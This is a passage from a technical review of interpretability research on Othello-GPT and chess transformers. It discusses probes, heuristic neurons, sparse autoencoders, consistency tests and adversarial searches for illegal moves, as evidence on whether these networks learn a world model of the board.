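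Maar gives an example from the 20th move of a game. Before the second layer, the probe read the disc on d4 as "theirs". The attention part changed this to "mine", the disc's colour before the latest move, apparently because the disc had flipped three moves earlier. The feed-forward part of the same layer then correctly changed it back to "theirs", because the latest move had captured the disc. A single neuron made this last change, and its weights suggest that it responds when a new disc on f6, g7 or h8 captures along the diagonal that ends at c3.

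To test how far this holds, Maar reduced the activations at each position to their "mine", "theirs" and "flipped" directions plus an average, and checked whether attention still produced the same colours. Across 64,000 games, it produced the same colours for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% at some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

### A heuristic that misfires

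Lin and colleagues' main example concerns the top of the fifth column. They call the squares A4, B4, C4 and D4, which are e1, e2, e3 and e4 in tournament notation. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note published with the post, describes how neuron 421 in the second layer implements this rule:

If a player has just moved to e1, and e2 and e3 are occupied, push e2, e3 and e4 towards "theirs".

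The rule often gives the right answer, because a disc on e1 can capture down the column, and the captured discs then belong to the opponent of the player to move. But it ignores who owned the discs, so it gives the same answer whether or not there was anything to capture. This heuristic applies only to this column, and the network has no general version of it for other parts of the board.

The note tests the rule on 50 games. In 13 of them, e2 and e3 did not both end up as "theirs" after the move to e1. In six of those games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one belonged to the player to move, and the neuron fired anyway. Later computation corrected the error by the fifth layer in all seven games.

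The network uses another neuron, in the first layer, to check whether e2 is empty. Three attention heads indicate whether anyone has played e2. If nobody has, this neuron fires and suppresses neuron 421. The note doesn't show how the corresponding check for e3 works.

This rule explains only part of the change that led to its discovery. In the original game, e3 went from uncertain to "theirs" between the first and second layers. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of that shift, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from the signal that a player had just moved to e1, so the rule accounts for 20–25% of the shift by the note's estimate. Two other neurons that push the same column towards "theirs" supplied another 30%. If most discs depend on this many overlapping rules, no single neuron has much effect.

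Lin and colleagues also saw the probe's reading of many squares switch back and forth over the first five layers, as expected if the network adds up imperfect clues. They used a single probe, fitted at a later layer, so some of the switching could come from its poor fit to the early layers. Their best guess is that the network has only a collection of independent heuristics, but they call the post an interim report and can't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

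Maar also ran a larger test of the network's capture rules. Maar listed rules by direction, number of discs captured and the square at the end of the line, and assigned neurons to each rule if they were more active when it applied. At each move, Maar replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages. If the assigned neurons were enough to compute the captures, the probe should still have shown the right discs flipping. In most layers, the result was no better than when every neuron was averaged. It improved only in later layers, where so many neurons had been assigned that few were replaced. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, but also says a bug could have caused the result. The network might still use heuristics but spread each one over many neurons.

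The probe's readings of the board closely follow the capture rule, however the network computes it. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which the last move flipped exactly one disc. They replaced that move with another legal one that didn't flip the disc, then compared the probe's output for that disc in the two versions. The difference between its "mine" and "theirs" scores shifted by about 14. That shift could take the odds from about 1,000 to 1 for one owner to about 1,000 to 1 for the other. The two versions differ only in the last move, so the earlier moves can't explain the change.

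### From the board to the legal moves

With mine/theirs labels, a short formula gives the rule for a legal move on square s:

legal(s) = empty(s) AND, for some direction d and some n ≥ 1, theirs(s + d) AND … AND theirs(s + nd) AND mine(s + (n+1)d).

Each choice of s, d and n gives one pattern of squares that makes a move legal. A corner has 18 patterns, because a move there can capture one to six discs in each of three directions. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns on the whole board.

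They found 610 neurons that each respond to a group of these patterns for a single move, with F1 scores above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. The neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers cover 75.2% of all patterns. That may be an underestimate, because the total of 1,036 seems to include 76 patterns for moves to the four centre squares, which are never empty. Without those, the share could be as high as 81%.

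Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer lowers the scores of moves that already score high, because the ideal forecast gives every legal move the same probability.

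Maar found another sign of redundancy. The last feed-forward part normally receives everything the network has computed at the current position. When Maar gave it only the outputs of the first layer and the last attention part, the network's favourite move was illegal in only 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. This means that the information needed to choose a legal move reaches the output by more than one route. It doesn't mean that the network skips the board, because the last attention part can read the current position as well as earlier ones.

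### How many neurons follow simple rules

Lin and colleagues searched for neurons that fit patterns they already had in mind. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead tested how well a short rule could predict each neuron's activity. They used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether a square is empty or whether its disc has just flipped.

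In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Such rules were most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network uses the board to work out moves. The other neurons may depend on longer rules, on combinations of neurons, or on quantities that don't reduce to yes-or-no questions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons' activity with the trees' predictions, but when they used each neuron's average activity instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

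The trees used the real board as input, so a good fit does not by itself show that a neuron reads the network's internal board. But trees given the board that the probe decoded from the activations fit about as well. The squares the trees relied on also overlapped more with the squares indicated by the neurons' input weights than did the squares chosen by two simpler methods.

For each playable square, the researchers then chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one of the two, switched off every neuron whose tree responded to it, and compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

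| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares, chosen pattern | All 60 squares, other pattern | 48 outer squares, chosen pattern | 48 outer squares, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

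The effect on the chosen pattern is between two and ten times as large, depending on the measure. The abstract's figure of 5–10 times fits only the stricter measures on the outer squares. Even there, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The neurons help predict the moves that their trees describe, but Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must also have other ways to predict them.

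### What sparse autoencoders find

Probes and decision trees start from facts a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns features from the activations, so it could show whether the network's natural units are squares, patterns or something else.

Du and colleagues found features for corners and edges in the first layer. In the second and fourth layers, they found more activity around the centre, where discs flip often. They also found features in the second to fourth layers that seemed to mark stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. These features varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they might be combinations of corner and edge features.

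Sparse autoencoders recover the board much less completely than linear probes do. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues which, according to its title, found only 9 of 180 board features with sparse autoencoders. In their own comparison, Cao and colleagues took the single best feature for each label on each square and averaged the F1 scores. The best autoencoders scored about 0.5 out of a possible 0.667. A linear probe reads the board from the same layer with over 99% accuracy, so the information is there. The autoencoders' weaker results may mean that the network doesn't store the board as one separate feature per square, or that the autoencoders divide it up badly.

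### When the network breaks the rules

A program that applied the rules exactly would never make an illegal move, so the network's errors could reveal where its method falls short. Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into three classes:

- moves to a square that is already occupied
- moves to an empty square that capture nothing
- moves that would be legal only for the other player, which are a special case of capturing nothing

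They had the network generate 1,000 complete games by drawing each move according to its own probabilities. Illegal moves were rare but became more of a problem as the games went on. The figure of 7.1% at move 58 is easy to misread. The caption calls it the probability that the next move is illegal, but the appendix defines the curve as the chance of at least one illegal move up to that point:

1 − ∏(1 − p(t)),

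where p(t) is the probability on illegal moves at step t. If the appendix is right, the average risk is only about 0.13% per move. In the games themselves, 11.5% contained an illegal move by the end.

The legality probes mentioned earlier test whether the activations reflect an illegal move made by someone else. Cao and colleagues took games of random legal moves, replaced one move with an illegal one, and fitted the probes to the activations at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the task also included classifying the type of violation, compared with 25% for guessing. Moves to occupied squares were the hardest to identify, even though occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute.

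Their other detector needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one position to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the vector after the sixth layer at move t. It compares this distance with the usual one for that stage of a legal game, and averages over a few moves before and after. Unusually short steps suggest an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector scored the illegal one higher 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did better on moves that capture nothing (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%). Measuring the distance between the features of the best sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to 75%.

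Heuristics like the one for e1 could explain this pattern, although Cao and colleagues don't test the idea. A legal move always flips discs, so the network has to relabel several squares. A move that captures nothing should trigger fewer of those changes, which would make the step shorter. But a second move to e1 would still meet the conditions for neuron 421, which are only that e1 has just been played and that the squares below it are occupied. The network could then update the board much as it would after a legal move, and the violation would be harder to detect.

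### Do heuristics rule out a world model?

A network made of heuristics can have a world model under the definition proposed by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* The definition doesn't depend on how the network computes the state. By this definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, recovers the state from its activations. The network has learned that model only if no equally simple function recovers the state from the input, and it uses the model if its output depends on the state. The paper's example of a system with no model is a program that looks up its answers in a table of tic-tac-toe move lists. Such a program could be perfectly accurate without representing the board, whereas a network that uses a thousand rough rules to fill in a board and then chooses its moves from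 that board does represent it.

A network that relies on many local checks may still be using an algorithm. Another commenter on Lin and colleagues' post illustrates this with binary addition. People adding on paper work from right to left and carry as they go, but a parallel circuit can find all the carries at once. For each column, it checks whether some column to the right starts a carry and every column in between passes it on. Each check looks like an isolated rule about a few digits, but together they add correctly every time. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules.

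For legal moves, the formula above generates all of Lin and colleagues' patterns, and a network with an accurate detector for each would apply the rule exactly. The neurons that detect these patterns are therefore parts of the full rule rather than heuristics, even though the network had to learn them separately for each square. The e1 rule, by contrast, is sometimes wrong and depends on other neurons to correct it. The case for a bag of heuristics is therefore stronger for how the network works out the board than for how it uses the board to find legal moves.

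A heuristic would count against a world model if it let the network predict moves without the board. The evidence includes some of these too:

| What researchers found | What it depends on | What it affects | Relation to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 421 | Latest move, occupied squares | Labels of e2, e3 and e4 | Helps compute it |
| Pattern neurons | Labels along a line | Score of one move | Read it |
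| Neurons that follow the move number | Stage of the game | Probably the scores of edge and corner moves | Bypass it |
| Higher scores for empty squares next to a disc | Occupied squares | Scores of possible moves | Bypasses the colours |

The last two could give the network a rough first guess, since corners are impossible early in the game and every legal move is next to a disc. But they don't determine which of the neighbouring squares are legal.

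The best evidence for a more serious bypass comes from late in the game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg recorded the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the highest-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The network may not need every square to find the legal moves, but the trend remained when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, and then only the squares that made the moves legal.

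A shortcut would be useful at that stage because few squares are empty and a large share of them are legal, so the network might need to know only that a square is empty and surrounded by certain discs. But the edits described earlier worked almost as well after move 30 as they did overall. They would have failed if the network had relied mainly on a shortcut that ignored the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the network uses several methods in parallel, or that it makes an early guess and later refines it with the board.

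Most of the evidence therefore points to heuristics that compute the board, with some shortcuts that bypass it. The frequent-pattern reading is right that much of the network's computation relies on local regularities tied to particular squares, but wrong that the network predicts moves without tracking the game. It is less clear whether the network needs this many heuristics. Lin and colleagues note that it may be so large for its task that it has room to store thousands of them, and they propose training smaller networks. Some commenters suspect that a collection of heuristics is close to the best that eight layers can do. In either case, rules learned from random games may be less reliable on sequences that random play rarely produces.

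## Whether the model treats equal positions as equal

The two openings compared earlier, f5-f6-e6 and e6-f6-f5, lead to the same board with the same player to move. The table shows both move by move.

| Move | Player | One order | Discs that turn over | Another order | Discs that turn over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5, to black | e6 | e5, to black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5, to white | f6 | e5, to white |
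| 3 | Black | e6 | e5, to black | f5 | e5, to black |

Both games end with black discs on d5, e4, e5, e6 and f5 and white discs on d4 and f6. White is to move and has two legal replies, d6 and f4. All later legal moves are also the same, through the end of the game. A network that predicts from the board must therefore allow the same continuations after both openings, while one that follows frequent sequences may allow different ones. Comparing a network's predictions requires no probe or edit.

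### Two tests from automata theory

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests. It describes a game as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every state and legal move. In Othello, a state is a board together with the player to move. The compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are legal after one list but not the other.

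The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s. Let L(s) be the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal after the move list s. Two lists are equivalent if

L(s₁) = L(s₂).

According to the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a game if and only if the game's move lists fall into a finite number of groups of equivalent lists, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. A state is therefore the information that determines which sequences of moves can legally follow. This is close to the causal state discussed earlier, but it is defined by legality instead of probability.

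Any two states of this smallest automaton differ in at least one continuation, but the difference may take many moves to appear. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect Four with seven columns. Players drop discs until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if the board has 1,000 rows, the model's moves are still legal in more than 99% of states.

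The tests therefore use the shortest continuations that separate two states, which Vafa and colleagues call the boundary. For the two five-move games compared earlier, the boundary includes c5, d3 and d7, which White can play only after the first game, along with longer continuations. There are two scores for a pair of different states:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
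- Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂.

If both lists lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty. The network then scores 1 if its boundary is also empty, and 0 if it accepts even one continuation after s₁ that it rejects after s₂.

Networks like these never give a move exactly zero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if every move in it has a probability above 1%. Since they can't check every continuation, they sample 30 from the network's predictions after s₁ and check whether the network also accepts them after s₂.

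Their experiment with taxi routes shows why both tests are needed. They trained a transformer on 91 million random walks through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. The turn it rated most likely was almost always legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with 99% accuracy. The model also told different states apart almost perfectly, but it passed the compression test only half the time. It passed every time when the researchers compared just the next turn, so its predictions for equal positions differed only further along the route.

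In Othello, the two tests check different versions of the frequent-pattern reading. A predictor based on recent moves could fail the compression test on the two openings in the table. A predictor that tracks only who played where would pass on that pair but fail to separate the two five-move games.

### What the tests found for Othello-GPT

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, with 1,000 samples per test.

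| Network | Equal boards, precision | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games passes both tests almost perfectly. This is strong evidence for the world-model reading, and it doesn't depend on a probe. The equal boards are ones that at least two of 1,000 random games reached, so nearly all of them must come from the opening. But the continuations run to the end of the game, so 30 of them contain roughly 1,500 moves, and a single disagreement is enough to fail the test.

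The network trained on championship games does no better than the untrained one on equal boards. Its score probably exaggerates how differently it treats these boards, because the 1% threshold suits random games much better than human games. In random games with ten legal moves, each legal move should get a probability of about 10% and every illegal move about 0%, so no move is near the threshold. In human games, a legal but poor move could easily get 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after another, which the test would count as a complete failure. The threshold can also lower the scores on different boards, because the test counts a legal move that people rarely play as one the network predicts to be illegal.

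For a network trained on shortest taxi routes, lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million raised the score on equal states from 0.10 to 0.70. But its recall on different states rose only from 0.18 to 0.29, so the threshold doesn't explain all of its failures.

Even an ideal forecast of human games might differ slightly between two move orders that reach the same board, because an unusual order could indicate a weaker player, who would be likely to choose different moves later. In random games, the move order contains no such information. Move order never affects which moves are legal, but a test that infers legality from a probability threshold can wrongly count a difference in likelihood as a difference in legality.

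### Replacing some of the moves

Vafa and colleagues also had the network generate games while they replaced some of its moves, a test that doesn't use the threshold. At each step, there was a fixed chance that they replaced the network's move with another legal move, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of games in which the network made no illegal move.

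| Chance of replacement per move | Championship, random | Championship, lowest-ranked | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The championship network's collapse is less severe than it looks, because a single illegal move spoils a whole game. The move it ranks highest is illegal about 5% of the time in real tournament games. If errors were independent, a network with that error rate would complete only about 6% of games when it chose 54 of the 60 moves, close to the 5% in the table for a 10% chance of replacement.

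The perfect score without replacements is more surprising. When the network chooses every move, it presumably produces sequences that were common in its training data. Its error rate rises on very unfamiliar boards. With half the moves replaced at random, a success rate of 1% implies that roughly 14% of the network's own moves were illegal.

Cao and colleagues take these results as a sign that the championship network has probably memorised sequence statistics. If it had memorised only whole sequences, it should have done much worse on these boards. But local regularities, such as playing on empty squares next to existing discs, might be enough to explain the 14% error rate, so the result doesn't show that the network tracks the board either.

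### What a network falls back on in a new task

A network might use the board to predict moves but not to learn something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning networks (training them further on a new task).

1. Assign each distinct board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 move lists, each with the label of the board it leads to.
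3. Have the fine-tuned network label other move lists.
4. Repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels.

Because the labels are random, the network's guesses for boards outside the 100 examples can't be marked right or wrong, so Vafa and colleagues measure how those guesses vary across the repetitions. Two lists that lead to the same board should always get the same label, and two that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. The paper scores these two properties separately, with 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for an uninformative network.

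In a random sample, two move lists usually lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by recognising reordered lists. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers chose a board that many ten-move openings reach and used 210 legal orderings of those openings' moves. Lists with the same moves can then lead to different boards, as in the two five-move games.

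Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and at least 99.2% of each network's highest-ranked moves were legal. The trained transformer's equal-board score was 0.703, almost the same as the 0.708 of an untrained network. Its score for different boards was 0.624, down from 0.843 without training. They conclude that the networks do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

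They suggest that the networks instead group boards by their legal moves. The transformer's score for separating different boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they did not, and all five kinds of network showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The output boards often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to recover just enough of the board to work out the next move.

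The low scores for different boards are weaker evidence against a world model than they seem. The labels are random, so two boards that differ in one disc should get unrelated labels. But a network that stores the board along linear directions gives those boards very similar activations, so after 100 examples it would probably give them the same label. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, which could explain part of the difference between 0.458 and 0.625.

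The result for equal boards is harder to dismiss. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for different boards rose to 0.853, but its score for equal boards fell to 0.578. A network that used only the board would score 1 on equal boards with any number of examples. The fine-tuned transformer evidently also used information about how the game reached the board.

This is compatible with the edits, which changed predictions by altering the model's board representation in the middle layers. Fine-tuning on a new task usually starts from the last layer's activations, where Othello-GPT has already turned much of the board information into move predictions. Those activations may therefore be organised around legal moves even if the network computed the moves from a board representation.

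Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on tasks whose answers depend more naturally on the board. The table compares the accuracy of transformers with and without earlier training on Othello moves.

| Task | Without earlier training | With earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
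| Whether Black has more discs along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All five kinds of network improved on all three tasks. Counting discs by colour requires information about captures, so training on moves had given the networks some of this information in a form they could use for a new task.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the random-label test also do better on these tasks. They give correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, without their signs. The published scores point the other way. The paper combines the two scores into the ratio

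equal-board score / (1 − different-board score).

The correlation of this ratio with accuracy is −0.96 for the edge task and about −0.48 for the majority task. These values match the reported correlations in magnitude but have the opposite sign. Most of the edge result comes from one untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio and poor accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the random-label test predicts how well a network learns useful tasks that depend on the board.

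### Searching for sequences that cause errors

A network can have a low average error rate and still fail in rare positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for such positions in chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. No number of successful games can prove that a network is sound, because a single counterexample would show that it isn't.

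An attacking program plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black and always chooses its highest-ranked move. For each of its possible moves, the attacker checks the network's predicted replies. The main attack picks the move that makes any single illegal reply most probable. A variant picks the move that gives all illegal replies the highest total probability. The attack succeeds if the network ever replies illegally, including by ending the game when it isn't over.

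Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million weights each, using six datasets and four training objectives. The standard objective is to predict the next token (a square or a promotion piece) in the recorded game. The alternative is to give equal probability to every square from which the player can legally move a piece, and then to every square that piece can reach. The other two each combine one of these with a linear probe for the board, trained together with the network.

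Each attack started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training games. The table gives the variant's success rates for the first two objectives and the share of legal moves on ordinary test games under the standard one.

| Training games | Legal moves, standard objective | Attack succeeds, standard objective | Attack succeeds, all legal moves as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
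| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by the chess program Stockfish | 99.8% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million by people on Lichess | 99.9% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the networks is sound. A network whose moves are legal 99.9% of the time in ordinary games can still fail almost every time against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. For the network trained on 10 million random games with the standard objective, about half of the main attack's successes were wrong predictions that the game had ended, rather than illegal piece moves.

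With the standard objective, the networks trained on large sets of purposeful games seem the most reliable, which is the opposite of the Othello result. This is partly because their games started from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity also tested the Lichess network after random openings that were not in its training data. The main attack's success rate rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. These openings were also longer, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

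The Lichess network may also have fewer chances to make a mistake. Its games against an opponent that moved at random lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, probably because it could checkmate that opponent quickly. When the training target was all legal moves, these games lasted 132 moves.

The success rates therefore make the all-legal-moves objective look worse than it is. After training on 10 million random games, networks with this objective lasted an average of 81 moves against the main attack, compared with 52 for networks with the standard objective. Many broke down suddenly after move 150, the maximum length of a training game. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the networks don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of game length. But their GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each place in the move list, and the vectors for places beyond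 the longest training game are never trained. Those untrained vectors could cause the breakdown, and it is weak evidence about how the networks handle shorter games.

### Does the board in the probe drive the chess predictions?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes recover has no causal role in most of these networks. An attack that chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible increased the probe's errors, but it made the network trained on 10 million random games fail in only 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves. Training the network and probe together raised the probe's accuracy to nearly 100% but didn't make the network more reliable, since the main attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with joint training and 97.2% without it.

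The probe also usually read the board correctly when the network made an illegal move. In the attack on the probe, only 14% of the illegal moves by the network trained on 10 million random games would have been legal on the board the probe read. This figure should have been much higher if the network had been choosing legal moves from an incorrect board.

These results are evidence that the network doesn't choose its move from a board representation in the last layer, the only layer Balogh and Jelasity probed. They don't rule out that the network uses one earlier, as Othello-GPT does in its middle layers.

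The same limitation applies to another test, which compared the direction that would most reduce the probe's error with the direction that would most reduce the prediction error. The two were almost at right angles, which Balogh and Jelasity interpret as independence. But unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, and the two would not have to align in a network that had already turned the board into move scores.

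A correct board followed by an illegal move may instead mean that the network makes its mistake when it applies the rules. The main attack produced more such errors than the weaker attacks did, for example moving a blocked piece or moving a piece in a direction it can't go. The chess edits described earlier, on a different network, also suggest that a board representation can affect predictions. A better test for these 24 networks would be to edit the board representation at each layer and check which predicted moves change.

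### Is narrow training data to blame?

The championship network may have failed because it saw too few kinds of position in training, not because of a limit on what such networks can learn. It was trained on human games, but Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests used boards from random games. Even the pair of openings at the start of this section could be a harder test for it than for the synthetic network. The two openings are mirror images, and Black's four possible first moves are equivalent by symmetry. Human players therefore lose nothing by always starting with f5, so a collection of their games might contain very few that start with e6.

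This reply is right about Othello. The synthetic network, which has the same design and the same task of predicting the next move, passes both consistency tests almost perfectly. Learning from moves alone can therefore produce a network that treats equal positions as equal.

The synthetic network also trained on far more games than the championship network (20 million compared with about 112,000), so the comparison doesn't show that variety is the decisive factor. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on 500,000 random games and 500,000 high-quality ones, and their main attacks defeated both almost every time. Against random moves, the network trained on random games failed more often (in 95% of games compared with 82%). The amount of data may therefore matter as much as its variety.

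A large and varied dataset isn't always enough either. The taxi network trained on 91 million random walks still failed half of its compression tests, and nearly every directed attack succeeded against the chess network trained on 10 million random games. Chess has more complicated rules than Othello, so the chess network may need more games, but these results don't show how many.

Narrow data explains why a network might not learn to track the board, but a network that did track it would not need a familiar route to the position. For the championship version of Othello-GPT, the evidence fits a partial board combined with cues from familiar sequences better than it fits consistent tracking. The network's failures could come from too little data or too little variety. To help separate these explanations, researchers could train one network on 20 million random games and another on 20 million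 purposeful games with varied openings, then test both on boards from each source. If the second network also treated equal boards as equal, the championship network's failures would probably come from too little data. If it failed mainly on boards from random games, lack of variety would be a more likely cause.

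## Whether the result holds for other rules, notations, architectures and games

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that read standard Othello in one notation. If researchers rename the squares but keep the rules, each game still leads to the same board, so a representation of the board can stay the same, but one tied to particular tokens has to change. If they keep the names but change the rules, the same moves can lead to a different board. A representation of the board then has to change, but a record of who played where does not.

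Renaming the squares is a weaker test of the frequent-pattern reading than changing the rules. A network that has learned only which squares tend to follow which can reuse those patterns under new names as easily as it could reuse a board. But changing the rules also changes which moves are common, and that alone could make a network's activations differ between two games. The clearest test uses a move list that is legal under both sets of rules, so that the input is identical and only the board differs.

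### Training one network on two games

*MetaOthello*, the source of the NoMidFlip rule described earlier, varies both the rules and the notation. Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting board, which moves are legal, and how a move changes the board.

| Game | Starting discs | Where a player may place a disc | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four in the centre | Where it traps opposing discs | All flip |
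| NoMidFlip | Four in the centre | Where it traps opposing discs | Only the two outermost in a line flip |
| DelFlank | Spread over the board | Next to one of the player's own discs | All leave the board |
| Iago | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Same as Classic, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled |

They trained four networks on 20 million random games of one kind, and four more on 40 million games, half from each of two kinds. All eight have the same size as Othello-GPT. Since the number of legal moves differs between games, they scored predictions with

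α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the ideal forecast, Q is the network's prediction and U gives every possible move the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from the ideal. A perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. With ten legal moves, a network that spreads 99% of its probability evenly over them scores about 0.995. Every network averaged above 0.98 on the games in its training data, and linear probes could read mine, theirs and empty in all of them.

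Chawla and colleagues then fitted a separate probe for each game in the mixed networks and compared the directions for the same fact, such as "c3 is mine", by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank. They also used one game's probe to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game, adding the probe's directions at all eight layers. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits with that game's own probe.

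This is unsurprising for NoMidFlip, because two directions with a similarity of 0.95 are nearly the same edit. The DelFlank result is more informative, though about two thirds of the edit still points the right way, which may be enough if the edit is strong. The results show that the network doesn't build a separate board for each game, but the two boards may not be identical.

### Scrambling the notation

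The input to the network trained on Classic and Iago doesn't indicate which notation a game uses. The two notations appear to use the same 64 tokens with different meanings, so the network has to infer the notation from the moves. The probe directions for the two notations had a similarity of 0.03, no higher than chance.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for a rotation that would match one set of directions to the other. Let A be the table of 192 directions for Classic and B the table for Iago. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the matrix R that minimises

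‖AR − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition allows R to turn the directions but not to stretch them or change the angles between them. After this alignment, the similarity rose to 0.98. For random vectors, the same procedure gave only 0.68, which is well above zero because a rotation in 512 dimensions can be adjusted in many ways to fit 192 directions. The angles among the directions are therefore nearly the same in both notations.

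However, random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. In any probe, the three directions for one square are related, because a higher score for one label means lower scores for the others. The contents of neighbouring squares are also related in real positions. A fairer baseline would use probes fitted to real boards encoded with random vectors, as Lee and colleagues did when they studied the board's layout.

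A second experiment avoids this problem by rotating the activations themselves. Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation from pairs of activations for the same game in both notations, pooling all layers and move positions. They then gave the network new Classic games, applied the rotation after one layer, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The network predicted the correct moves in Iago notation almost perfectly when they applied the rotation after any one of the first seven layers. Without the rotation, α was −2.9, far worse than guessing.

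After the first layer, such a rotation might only translate the names of the moves. By the fifth layer the activations contain the board, so the rotation's success there shows that the later layers can use a Classic board once it has been rotated into the Iago coordinates. This is good evidence that the network's computation doesn't depend on particular tokens, but it doesn't by itself rule out the frequent-pattern reading, because a network that had learned only move statistics could also store them for the two notations in forms that differ by a rotation.

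### Openings that are legal under two sets of rules

Classic and NoMidFlip give the same board until a move traps at least three discs in a line. After that, the boards can differ even though the move list may remain legal in both games. For a move x after such a list s, the ideal forecast is a weighted average:

P(x | s) = P(Classic | s) × P(x | s, Classic) + P(NoMidFlip | s) × P(x | s, NoMidFlip).

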